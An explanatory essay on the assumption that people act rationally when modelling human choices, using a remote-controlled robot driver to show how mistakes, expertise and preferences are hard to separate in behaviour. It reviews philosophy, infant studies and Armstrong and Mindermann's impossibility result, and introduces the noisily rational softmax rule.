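# The assumption of rational behaviour in modelling human actions, and the role of mistakes at low expertise

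## Goals, expertise and mistakes: what has to be worked out

In models of human action, the assumption of rational behaviour is that a person tends to choose what serves their own goals. Economists, psychologists, test designers and roboticists all use versions of it, often to infer what somebody wanted from what they did. Few of them think that people choose perfectly. In the common version, people make mistakes, and someone with little expertise in a task makes more of them than someone with a lot.

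Allowing for mistakes is sensible, but it makes people's goals harder to infer. If people never made mistakes, an observer could learn a good deal about their goals from each action. Once the observer allows for mistakes, almost any action has two explanations: the person wanted this, or the person wanted something else and got it wrong. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the goal she always had, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. The paper calls this kind of inference ill-posed, because the observations are sparse and the possible explanations many. An observer can only make progress with strong prior knowledge of what people are like.

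### The claim in three steps

The clearest short statement of the idea comes from robotics. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations*, wanted robots to learn from people who are not experts at what they are demonstrating. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. People are more likely to choose actions that fit their preferences.
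2. When a person's expertise is low, poor choices become more likely.
3. So the person's policy, meaning the probability with which they take each available action, depends on their preferences and their expertise together, and a record of their behaviour carries information about both.

They took the first step from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) defends predicting people's behaviour by treating them as rational agents. Baker and colleagues also credit the book, and write that people "tend to choose actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs". The phrase "given their beliefs" will matter for the driver discussed below.

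The definition of expertise came from educational testing. LaMar (2017), in *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model*, treats it roughly as a person's capability to pick the best actions for reaching the goal. She wanted to score students on the moves they make during a task as well as on the final result. On data from an educational game, her model's estimates correlated more strongly with a later test than those of a standard scoring model that used only outcomes. This gives some support to the second step, since it suggests that a student's choices along the way reflect something about expertise that the end result misses. But the data came from one game and the comparison concerned only expertise, so it is no evidence that anyone can recover preferences from the same moves.

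The third step is weaker than it looks. Even when two things both shape a record, it may be impossible to work out both from the record, just as knowing that two numbers add up to ten does not tell you what they are. This causes most of the difficulty in using the assumption.

### A driver, a shortcut and eight terms

Suppose a driver steers a delivery robot by remote control. The robot can cut through a restricted area or take a permitted route that is 2 minutes longer. The driver prefers to keep out of the restricted area and would accept a detour of up to *w* minutes to do so. If *w* = 5, the permitted route is better by 3 minutes for this driver, and in general it is better by *w* − 2 minutes. This example simplifies the one in Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, in which operators steered a robot past restricted areas they had drawn themselves.

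The driver example can illustrate all the basic terms. The figures below assume that the shortcut takes 6 minutes, the permitted route takes 8, and *w* = 5.

| Term | Meaning | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The action a person took where others were open to them, whether or not they thought about it | Turning into the restricted area, or driving on |
| Preference | How much a person values one outcome against another | Keeping out of the area is worth 5 minutes |
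| Reward function | Preferences written as numbers attached to situations and actions | −1 for each minute on the road, −5 for crossing the area |
| Action value | The total reward a person can expect from taking an action now and continuing from there | −11 for the shortcut, −8 for the permitted route |
| Policy | The probability with which a person takes each available action in each situation | Permitted route 70%, shortcut 30% |
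| Planner | Whatever turns the reward function into the policy, with its strengths and faults | The driver's reckoning of routes, attention and hands |
| Expertise | How reliably a person picks the actions that best serve their own preferences | How reliably this driver ends up on the permitted route |
| Mistake | A choice that serves the chooser's own preferences worse than another choice open to them | Taking the shortcut, at a loss of 3 minutes |

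The choice in the table can be accidental. If the driver's thumb slips on the joystick and the robot swerves into the restricted area, the swerve counts as a choice because the driver gave that command.

The action value includes everything that comes afterwards, which means it can depend on who is driving. Say the permitted route has a narrow gate, at which a practised driver loses no time and a beginner loses 4 minutes on average. With *w* = 5, the permitted route is better by 3 minutes for the practised driver and worse by 1 minute for the beginner. The beginner who takes the shortcut has little expertise at gates but has made no mistake about the route. (From here on, both routes are equally easy to drive.)

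When *w* − 2 is negative, as it is for a driver with *w* = 1, the shortcut serves the driver's own goals better. If that driver takes the permitted route out of inattention, they have made a mistake, even though they kept to the rules and their employer will be pleased. "Mistake" here refers only to choosing badly for one's own goals, whether or not the choice breaks a rule.

### Mistakes, and four things that resemble them

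It is easy to judge mistakes by somebody else's goals instead of the chooser's. Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, asked people online to do a simulated kitting task, moving components from containers onto a tray in a given layout. The researchers used a planning program's shortest solution to classify every available action as optimal, redundant or mistaken. This was a reasonable standard because the 28 people who finished had been told to use as few actions as possible. The resulting estimates of expertise correlated strongly with performance, and on average the method could tell novices from experts after observing a third of the novices' errors.

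But these were paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and the session took about an hour. Someone who mainly wanted to finish may have clicked quickly and accepted a few extra moves. The planner counted those moves as redundant, but they may have served the participant well. The agreement between estimated expertise and measured performance doesn't show whether they were mistakes, since both used the number of actions as the standard. In the 2020 study the team changed the standard to the person's own objective, as in the table's definition, so they now have to find out what that objective is.

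Unusual preferences are thus the easiest thing to mistake for low expertise. A driver with *w* = 30 will take a 25-minute detour to avoid a restricted area that others would readily cross, and given that preference, the detour is the right choice. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić warn of a related problem: a model that allows for only one style of expert play can label people who use another strategy as novices. This can still happen in newer work. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (Xu and Ji, 2026) estimates how sensitive each person's choices are to the value of the available actions, but uses the same action values for everybody. In logs from the game AQUALAB, people with higher estimates collected more reward, completed more tasks and played more efficiently. This is the expected pattern if the estimates measure expertise, but it could also appear if some people with low estimates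 were playing competently for something the shared values leave out, such as the pleasure of looking around.

Bad luck is different again, because the choice was good and only the result was poor. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the golfer chooses a club and a type of shot to attempt, and where the ball lands is uncertain, more so for difficult shots. A golfer who picks the right shot has made no mistake if the wind blows the ball off course. Likewise, a driver who takes the permitted route and gets stuck behind a van has made a sound decision, while a driver who speeds through the restricted area without causing harm has still chosen badly if *w* = 5. Whether a choice was a mistake depends on what the person could expect when they made it.

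In the golf case, if the action is "attempt this shot", a clumsy swing is part of the outcome, along with the wind. For the robot, the action is the steering command itself, so clumsiness is part of the choice. How the modeller defines the action therefore determines whether unsteady hands count as low expertise or bad luck.

A learner may also deliberately do something that looks like an error. For example, a new driver with *w* = 4 may not know how much time the shortcut saves, but think it saves 2 minutes with probability 0.9 and 6 minutes with probability 0.1. If it saves 2, a trial run loses them 2 minutes of value. If it saves 6, the shortcut beats the permitted route by 2 minutes on this trip and every later one. With fifty trips in all, the trial is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 100 = 8.2 minutes on average, so a sensible driver makes it. A single trial run looks just like a lapse, but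 the two should become distinguishable over time, because a driver who has found the answer has no reason to go on testing, whereas lapses need not stop.

Finally, the driver may not care which route they take. At *w* = 2 the two routes are worth the same, so neither choice is a mistake and the driver might as well toss a coin. An observer who sees the driver take each route half the time might think they are a complete beginner. The choice also matters little when *w* is close to 2. At *w* = 2.1 a wrong turn loses the driver six seconds, and even an expert might not bother to get it right.

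### What an occasional shortcut shows

Suppose that the driver takes the shortcut on three trips out of ten. If *w* were fixed at anything other than 2, and the driver knew the facts and chose perfectly, all ten trips would go the same way. So something varies from trip to trip, the driver chooses imperfectly, or the driver is close to indifferent. At least three explanations fit, and the mixture alone doesn't show which is right.

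The driver's concern may be weak. With *w* = 2.3, the permitted route is better by only 18 seconds, and a driver who is in a slight hurry or not paying much attention will often take the other route.

Alternatively, the driver may care a great deal but have poor control of the robot. With *w* = 12, each shortcut leaves them worse off by the equivalent of 10 minutes and annoys them, but the robot drifts at the junction and they cannot yet correct it. An observer would see the same ten trips in either case. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić had a broadly similar case, in which an operator's record fits two interpretations.

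The remaining explanation is a false belief. Suppose the driver has *w* = 6 and thinks the permitted route takes 10 minutes longer on market days, when it always takes 2 minutes longer. On market days they value the permitted route at 6 − 10 = −4 and cross the restricted area, but the true value is 6 − 2 = +4. Given the actual travel times, crossing is a mistake worth 4 minutes, but it is the right choice given what the driver believed, which is why the principle of rationality includes the words "given their beliefs".

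Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that an observer who explains an action by a false belief must also explain how the belief arose, because people normally come to know the relevant facts that their experience puts in front of them. Using last year's map could explain why a driver is wrong about where a restricted area is. A driver who drew the area on the map that morning could hardly be unaware of where it is, but could still be wrong about the length of the detour.

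In both robot studies, the researchers assume that the person and the robot share the same understanding of how the task works. This keeps the problem manageable, and it may be nearly true in a simulation with clear instructions. When the assumption fails, the model cannot represent the person's false belief, so the effects of that belief appear in the estimates as weak concern or low expertise. The market-day driver, for example, would wrongly seem to have little concern about restricted areas or limited skill at avoiding them.

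The distinction matters in practice because the three drivers need different things. The driver with weak concern needs a reason to care, or perhaps should be left alone. The driver with poor control needs practice or steering assistance, and Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimated expertise to decide how much help to give. The driver with the false belief needs a correct travel time, and steering assistance would only get in the way.

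Working out which driver one is dealing with takes six steps, and their order matters. First, the observer must justify the assumption of rational behaviour by asking whether this person was acting for goals in this task. The second step is to formalise the assumption, so that "more likely to choose" becomes a probability that data can contradict. Third, because the formula needs an account of mistakes, the observer must learn how they arise at low expertise in this task. A beginner who errs at random leaves a different record from one who always errs the same way. The fourth step is to ask whether the available data could separate preferences from expertise, even in principle. If they could, the fifth step is to estimate both. Finally, the observer must check the result against behaviour that was not used to produce it, such as the driver's next ten trips.

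## Deciding whether to assume that people act for their goals

An observer who wants to infer a driver's goals from the driver's trips needs some reason to think that the trips serve goals. Philosophers have mostly argued either that this assumption works, since people who make it predict each other well, or that nobody can ascribe a goal to anyone without it. Both arguments are good, but neither shows that people choose well, and an observer of beginners has to remember this.

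### Predicting people from what they ought to do

Dennett calls predicting people by treating them as rational agents adopting the intentional stance. The observer works out what somebody ought to believe given their situation, and what they ought to want, then expects them to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The observer starts with wants that need no justification, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds more particular wants as means to these. *True Believers* also allows for bizarre or self-destructive desires, but an observer who ascribes one must give a special explanation for it, as for a false belief. The observer also starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as the case requires.

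In chess, assuming that players act for their goals greatly narrows the moves an observer should expect. A typical position has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are sensible. An observer who expects a sensible move often can't say which one the player will choose, but can set aside most of the legal moves. The assumption helps less with beginners, who may see nothing wrong with a move that loses the queen, so an observer can set aside far fewer moves.

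Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an ordinary human and a Martian physicist who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner, and picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating what happens at every junction and near-collision on the route. Dennett concludes that the pattern of beliefs and desires is really there in people's behaviour, and that a Martian who never noticed it would be missing something.

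Success of this kind counts only if the prediction could have failed. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and that desire would keep still, and it does. But everyone already knew the lectern would keep still, and the desire was chosen to fit. People often explain human behaviour in the same way. An observer who sees the driver take the shortcut on a Tuesday, and concludes that the driver enjoys the restricted area on Tuesdays, has chosen a desire to fit the trip. So before trusting an ascribed goal, it's worth checking whether it predicts anything about the next trip that the observer didn't already know.

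### A rule of method that is strictly false

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar assumption by different reasoning. In *The Rationality Principle*, Popper (1967) argued that social scientists explain events by building models of typical situations, much as an astronomer explains eclipses with a lamp and two wooden balls. The astronomer needs Newton's laws to explain how the model moves, but the social scientist needs only to assume that people act appropriately to their situation, which includes their aims and what they know.

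Popper called this principle almost empty, and he also thought it false, because it is universal and people don't always act appropriately. His example was a flustered driver trying desperately to park where there is no space. He kept the principle anyway, as a good approximation and as a rule of method. Under this rule, when an explanation fails, researchers should blame their model of the situation and not the principle. He gave four reasons for keeping it.

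- Researchers already know that people are not perfectly rational, so they learn little by blaming the principle and may learn a lot by correcting the model.
- The principle is near enough to the truth that when a theory fails badly, the main fault usually lies elsewhere.
- Nobody has a good replacement, and without one a researcher can invent a fresh kind of irrationality for every case.
- Rival theories nearly all share the principle, so a test between them doesn't test it.

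This is sound advice for the robot driver up to a point. If an observer thinks that *w* = 5 and the driver keeps taking the shortcut, the observer should first check whether the gate was shut, or whether the driver thought the detour was longer than it is. But an observer who always follows the policy will never conclude that the driver simply chose badly. Popper softened the policy by counting knowledge and skill as parts of the situation, so a beginner who avoids a narrow gate because they would lose 4 minutes there is acting appropriately. He did not count differences in how well people assess or understand a situation, and he said that because of these differences some people will act appropriately and others won't. So some of what an observer would call low expertise is consistent with Popper's principle, and the rest is evidence against it.

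Critics have disagreed about how false Popper thought the principle was. Lagueux (1993), in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, reads him as saying that it holds in the great majority of cases, with occasional exceptions. Lagueux also finds a flaw in the policy. The description of what the flustered driver wanted and saw may be true, and then it makes no sense to blame that description for the failure. It is also hard to say which cases are exceptions. The driver may know that the car won't fit and be letting off steam, in which case his manoeuvres suit his purposes well.

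Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, rejects the statistical reading and treats the principle as an idealisation, like a pendulum without air resistance. Physicists who use that model don't claim that most pendulums swing in a vacuum. They start from the ideal case and add corrections. Miller gives an example from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk. Suppose you receive $200 and may then take another $100 for certain or an even chance of another $200. Alternatively, you receive $400 and must either hand back $100 or accept an even chance of handing back $200. Both choices leave you with either $300 for certain or an even chance of $200 or $400. Yet people who take the certain option in the first case tend to gamble in the second. Prospect theory keeps the assumption that people like gains and dislike losses, but corrects the assumed value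 they put on each.

Miller's version is better for modelling beginners. Treating mistakes as rare exceptions gives an observer little basis for understanding somebody who makes them every few minutes. With Miller's version, the observer can ask which corrections the task needs. The drawback is that the principle can't explain the corrections, so someone who wants to know why people hate losing has to look to psychology or biology.

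A harder objection is that the assumption may be too empty to test. Miller quotes the philosopher Merrilee Salmon, who argued that with enough ingenuity one can find beliefs and desires that make any action rational. A principle that permits every action is empty, but if researchers restrict the beliefs and desires enough to give it content, it turns out to be false. Another philosopher, Peter Winch, showed how easily this happens with the example of a man playing chess against his boss. The man may want to win, or he may want to flatter the boss by losing. If he gives away a rook, an observer can call the move a blunder or a success, depending on which aim the observer assumes.

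Miller answers that the observer needs evidence about aims and beliefs that doesn't come from the action in question, and that asking people is one way to get it. He admits that this gives up part of the principle's appeal, because Popper had hoped to leave people's inner motives out of the model. I think the evidence is worth that loss. The assumption that people act for their goals rules out nothing by itself, but it rules out a good deal once we add, for example, that a driver said yesterday she would accept a five-minute detour.

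The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell's version of the assumption, in *The Knowledge Level* (1982), is that any agent with knowledge and goals will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This leaves less room for mistakes than Popper's version, because any failure has to come from missing knowledge. It reasonably describes a system that uses what it knows, but it fits badly with a driver who knows the right turning and forgets to take it.

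### Why nobody can ascribe goals without some charity

Donald Davidson argued that an observer has to assume people are mostly rational in order to interpret them at all, regardless of how well the assumption predicts what they do. An observer can't tell what somebody wants from an action without some idea of what they believe, and can't tell what they believe without some idea of what they want. A woman who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain, or may want shade. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to interpret people as holding mostly true and consistent beliefs, and as doing things that mostly make sense given those beliefs.

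We can call an action a mistake only when it is an exception among actions that worked. Suppose a man says he wants tea and then pours the water on the floor. An observer might think he slipped. But if he then puts the kettle in his bed, and everything else he does is just as unrelated to making tea, the claim that he wants tea eventually loses its meaning, because nothing he does counts as trying to get any.

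In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief*, Richard Grandy (1973) pointed out a flaw in the simplest form of charity. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. He can see a man holding a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who wants Paul's beliefs to be true would say, absurdly, that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which an interpreter assumes that other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. On this principle, Paul made a mistake that anyone might have made.

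The principle of humanity is a better guide than the principle of charity for judging low expertise, because it lets the observer attribute errors to a person as long as they are understandable. But neither principle implies that a person will act sensibly in a particular task. Most of what people do in a day, such as opening doors and finishing sentences, makes sense, and this is enough to satisfy Davidson's principle of charity even if they are very bad at steering a robot.

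### How people read one another

Psychologists have found something like the intentional stance in one-year-old infants. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The new animations showed either the same jump, which now served no purpose, or a straight path that the infants had never seen. The infants looked longer at the jump. Longer looking is usually taken as a sign of surprise in such studies, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available path. A control group, which had first watched the same jumps with the obstacle out of the way, so that the jumps never had a purpose, showed no such preference.

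In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. The paper proposes that infants who saw her hands occupied thought she used her forehead because she couldn't use her hands, while those who saw her hands free assumed she had some other reason. Other researchers have since proposed a simpler explanation. When the adult's hands were free, she rested them on the table, as infants need to do to lean forward, so the infants may have just copied the posture they could manage. The experiment with the circles doesn't have this problem, since nobody had to copy anything.

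Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested a mathematical version of the idea with adults. Participants watched an agent move through a simple maze with several marked places and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of models that assume a roughly efficient agent and infer its goal from its movements. When a model allowed the agent to change its goal on the way, its output had a correlation above 0.9 with the average ratings. In the first experiment, a crude rule that used only the agent's latest movement did almost as well. So the researchers also showed people more of the path and asked where the agent had been heading at an earlier moment. The crude rule matched these answers less well than the model did.

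These experiments study how observers interpret behaviour. The researchers drew the circles and the paths, so there was no person whose real goals the infants or the adults could get right or wrong. The results support the claim that people share the assumption from about their first birthday. This explains why two people who watch the same driver often agree about what the driver wants, though both could be wrong.

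### Interpreting people who reason badly

The philosopher Stephen Stich, a critic of Dennett, thought that the intentional stance goes wrong when people make ordinary mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's claim that when a prediction fails, observers first suppose that the person lacked some information or had other goals, and question the person's rationality only later. Stich's counterexample is a boy with a lemonade stand who gives him 2 cents too little change. Stich first supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

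That boy is an ideal example of low expertise. He wants to give the right change and has the relevant facts, but he still gets it wrong. An observer who may only ascribe the beliefs and desires of an ideally rational agent cannot describe him. Such an observer also cannot describe Stich's astronaut, who can see the asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. Desires raise the same difficulty. Stich mentions a man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but buys the bar and eats it anyway. Most people would say that he wanted the chocolate, whether or not he should have wanted it.

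Dennett did not think people are perfectly rational. In *True Believers* he concedes that everyone forgets things and gets tired. He holds that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, the intentional stance gives no stable answer about what they believe, and there may be no fact of the matter. This is plausible for self-deception but seems wrong for the lemonade boy, because he clearly can't subtract very well yet.

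Stich keeps part of Dennett's view, which he illustrates with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. The data on his desk logically entailed that there was danger, but nobody could have known this until a professor proved a new theorem six months later. Otto's simpler job was to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. The light flashed and he did nothing. Otto can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. People look instead for a hidden motive or a missing belief, because they can't imagine making that mistake themselves.

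This gives an observer a rule that fits well with Grandy's principle. If a beginner at the task could easily make the mistake, low expertise is a good first explanation. If it's hard to see how anyone could make it, the observer should ask whether the person wanted something else. The rule works less well when the observer is an expert, because experts are often bad at imagining what confuses beginners. An experienced robot driver may not understand why someone would steer left when the robot faces them and its left is their right.

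Stich finds hints in Dennett of the argument that evolution guarantees that people are mostly rational, and gives two reasons against it. First, natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may do very well. Second, even if selection did favour processes that yield true beliefs in the natural environment, those processes might not be rational ways of reasoning in general. The argument is therefore weak even for foraging, and it is barely relevant to remote-controlled robots.

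The philosopher Christopher Cherniak offered a more modest standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). An agent with a finite brain can't draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. To count as having beliefs and desires, it has to draw some of the appropriate conclusions and take some of the appropriate actions, but not all. This keeps what is right in Davidson's argument, because an agent who never did anything appropriate couldn't be said to have goals. It also allows for the boy and the astronaut. The standard doesn't specify how much is enough, but an observer of a particular task doesn't need a general threshold.

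In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued that errors in reasoning experiments should count as lapses in performance, or as effects of ignorance or misleading questions. He took the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics, where a fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the language. Even if this argument succeeds as a defence of human reason, it does little for the study of expertise, because a beginner at chess lacks competence at the game, however sound their logic may be in general.

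A more recent objection concerns the goals themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) criticises modelling human choice as the approximate satisfaction of preferences. It argues that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and that some of the things people value may not be comparable on one scale. For example, someone choosing between a career and a sick parent may hesitate, or decide differently on different days, without making a mistake. A single scale seems harmless for a driver who weighs saving two minutes against staying out of a restricted area, though even this driver may think of the area as off limits rather than as something to trade against time.

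### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot do without the assumption by collecting more behaviour. Their proof holds even if the observer already knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up, and exactly how the environment responds to each action, so that watching longer would add no information.

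They describe a person as a pair of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The pair is compatible with the observed policy π if *p* turns *R* into π, written *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible with the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose a driver always takes the permitted route by day and the shortcut at dusk. The natural explanation is that the driver wants to keep out of the restricted area but misses the turning in poor light. The first row below gives this explanation with the figures used earlier, and the other rows give explanations that fit the same trips equally well.

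| Planner | Reward function | What the driver is like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well by day, misses the turning at dusk | −1 for each minute, −5 for crossing the area | Wants to keep out, and errs at dusk |
| Ignores the reward function and always puts out this policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do, and never errs |
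| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always errs |
| The natural planner, reversed | +1 for each minute, +5 for crossing the area | Wants to cross and to dawdle, and succeeds only at dusk |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The greedy pair resembles Dennett's lectern, because it assigns a desire to fit each action. The reversed pair in the last row is more troubling because it keeps all the structure of the natural explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function cancels out, so for every sensible account of a person, there is another that fits the same behaviour but in which the person wants the opposite.

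Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but this does no harm because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. When people choose perfectly, an observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching them in enough different environments. This doesn't help if the planner is unknown, because each rival pair of planner and reward can explain the behaviour in those environments too.

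A helper who doesn't know the reward function can cause a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever such a helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. In the simplest case, the helper must send the robot down one of two routes, which the driver values at +1 and −1, without knowing which one the driver prefers. Picking the wrong route gives a loss of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1, whichever route the driver prefers, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

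### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The obvious reply is that nobody believes the strange rows of the table, because they are contrived. Scientists always face endless hypotheses that fit the data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously and make it precise. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument then goes as follows:

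1. From any compatible pair one can recover the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy by a short addition. For the planner that ignores rewards, the addition amounts to "do this whatever the reward". For the greedy planner, it amounts to "give 1 for this, and choose the highest".
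3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. The reversed twin of a sensible pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

A preference for simplicity therefore can't single out the sensible pair. The paper also argues that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, because a sensible pair has to contain many details about human failings. For instance, it has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what this particular person will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, about which choices are rational, so any particular verdict adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

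They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible code and everything else is enormously long. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above take little code, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

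Another limit is that two pairs that are "about as simple" can still have very different prior probabilities. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than its reversed version starts out roughly a thousand times as probable. But a difference that small can change direction with the choice of language, and the number of bits a minus sign takes is an odd basis for judging what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and proposals that the planner and the reward function should be similarly complex, but neither solves the problem.

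Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had reached a similar conclusion informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He thought that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knew how to produce any reasonable account of what that person wants. To help people do better than they already do, an observer has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard as mistakes. This requires a model of mistakes, which better predictions of behaviour don't supply.

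Successful prediction is the usual evidence for a model of human action, and Dennett relies heavily on it. The theorem doesn't cast doubt on it as evidence about what people will do. Someone who supposes that the driver wants to avoid the area may well predict tomorrow's trips correctly, while an observer who only lists past trips predicts nothing. But the reversed pair makes exactly the same predictions as the sensible one. A correct forecast therefore supports the policy, but doesn't favour either way of splitting it into wants and failings.

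Dennett considered the possibility that radically different interpretations could work equally well, and thought it negligible in practice for creatures as complex as human beings. I don't think Armstrong and Mindermann's result refutes him, because his method uses more than prediction. The observer also ascribes the desires that a person ought to have, beginning with comfort and the absence of pain, which rules out the reversed driver from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann call such inputs normative assumptions, by which they mean beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. They conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree in their judgements of each other. The infant experiments are some evidence that one of these assumptions is in place early.

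The authors do not claim that the assumption of rational behaviour is the right one to add. Assuming that people always do the opposite of what they want would also narrow down the choice of reward function, and the theorem does not rule it out. The reasons to reject it are Davidson's argument that such a creature would have no recognisable goals, what people say they want, and what the observer knows about being human.

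Evidence about how somebody reached a decision can also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. If her decision procedure uses only the cards, the money explanation is the natural one. Her procedure gives the observer more information than her policy alone, but somebody still has to judge what its steps mean. Later work tries other ways round the theorem, all of which start by adding something to the evidence from behaviour.

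### The best action, or better actions more often

The assumption has a strong form, that people choose the best action open to them, and a weak form, that they are more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. Very little supports the strong form. Popper thought it false and gave the example of a man parking a car, and Stich's example of a boy who gives 2 cents too little change also refutes it. The bigger problem is practical, because an observer who assumes the strong form has to explain every mistake as a preference. If the driver misses the turning at dusk and enters a restricted area, the observer must conclude that the driver prefers restricted areas in poor light.

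The arguments support the weak form of the assumption, that people are more likely to take better actions than worse ones. A chess player probably picks one of the half-dozen sensible moves. Davidson's argument requires only that most actions make sense, and Cherniak's requires less than that. But these arguments support the claim only for a person's choices taken together, not for each single choice. The driver takes the worse route every time at dusk. People who gamble to avoid a loss but refuse the same gamble for a gain are also making a systematic mistake. In choices like these, the worse action is more likely, even though the person has goals and mostly acts on them.

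So an observer can reasonably assume that the driver wants something, that most of the driver's trips serve it, and that it's something a person might want. The observer has to check for the particular task whether a driver with this little practice is also more likely to take better actions than worse ones at this junction and in this light.

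## Writing the assumption as a formula

The claim that a driver takes better routes more often than worse ones is too vague to compare with a record of trips, because it holds whether six out of ten trips are permitted or all ten are. To make it precise, an observer needs a rule that turns the value of each action into the probability that the person takes it. The most popular rule uses one extra number.

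### The noisily rational rule

Under the noisily rational rule, which researchers also call softmax, the logit rule or Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(action value / τ). In full:

P(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*) / τ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*b*) / τ)

- P(*a*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in the situation they are in.
- *Q*(*a*) is the value of that action, −8 for the driver's permitted route and −11 for the shortcut when *w* = 5.
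- exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. It is always positive, so even a terrible action keeps some probability, and it grows with *x*, so a better action always gets more.
- Σ means adding up over every action *b* open to the person. Dividing by this total makes the probabilities sum to 1.
- τ is the temperature, a positive number in the same units as the values, which here are minutes.

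With only two actions, the probability that the person takes the better one reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/τ)), where *d* is how much better that action is. The table shows this probability.

| τ | Options 1 minute apart | Options 3 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 62% | 82% |
| 10 | 52% | 57% |

The driver who takes the permitted route on 70% of trips with *w* = 5 has a τ of about 3.5.

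The rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. At τ = 1, a driver takes the slower of two routes 27% of the time if it is 1 minute slower, 5% of the time if it is 3 minutes slower, and about once in 22,000 trips if it is 10 minutes slower. Each extra minute divides the odds of the mistake by about 2.7. This pattern is an empirical claim about people's mistakes and could be false.

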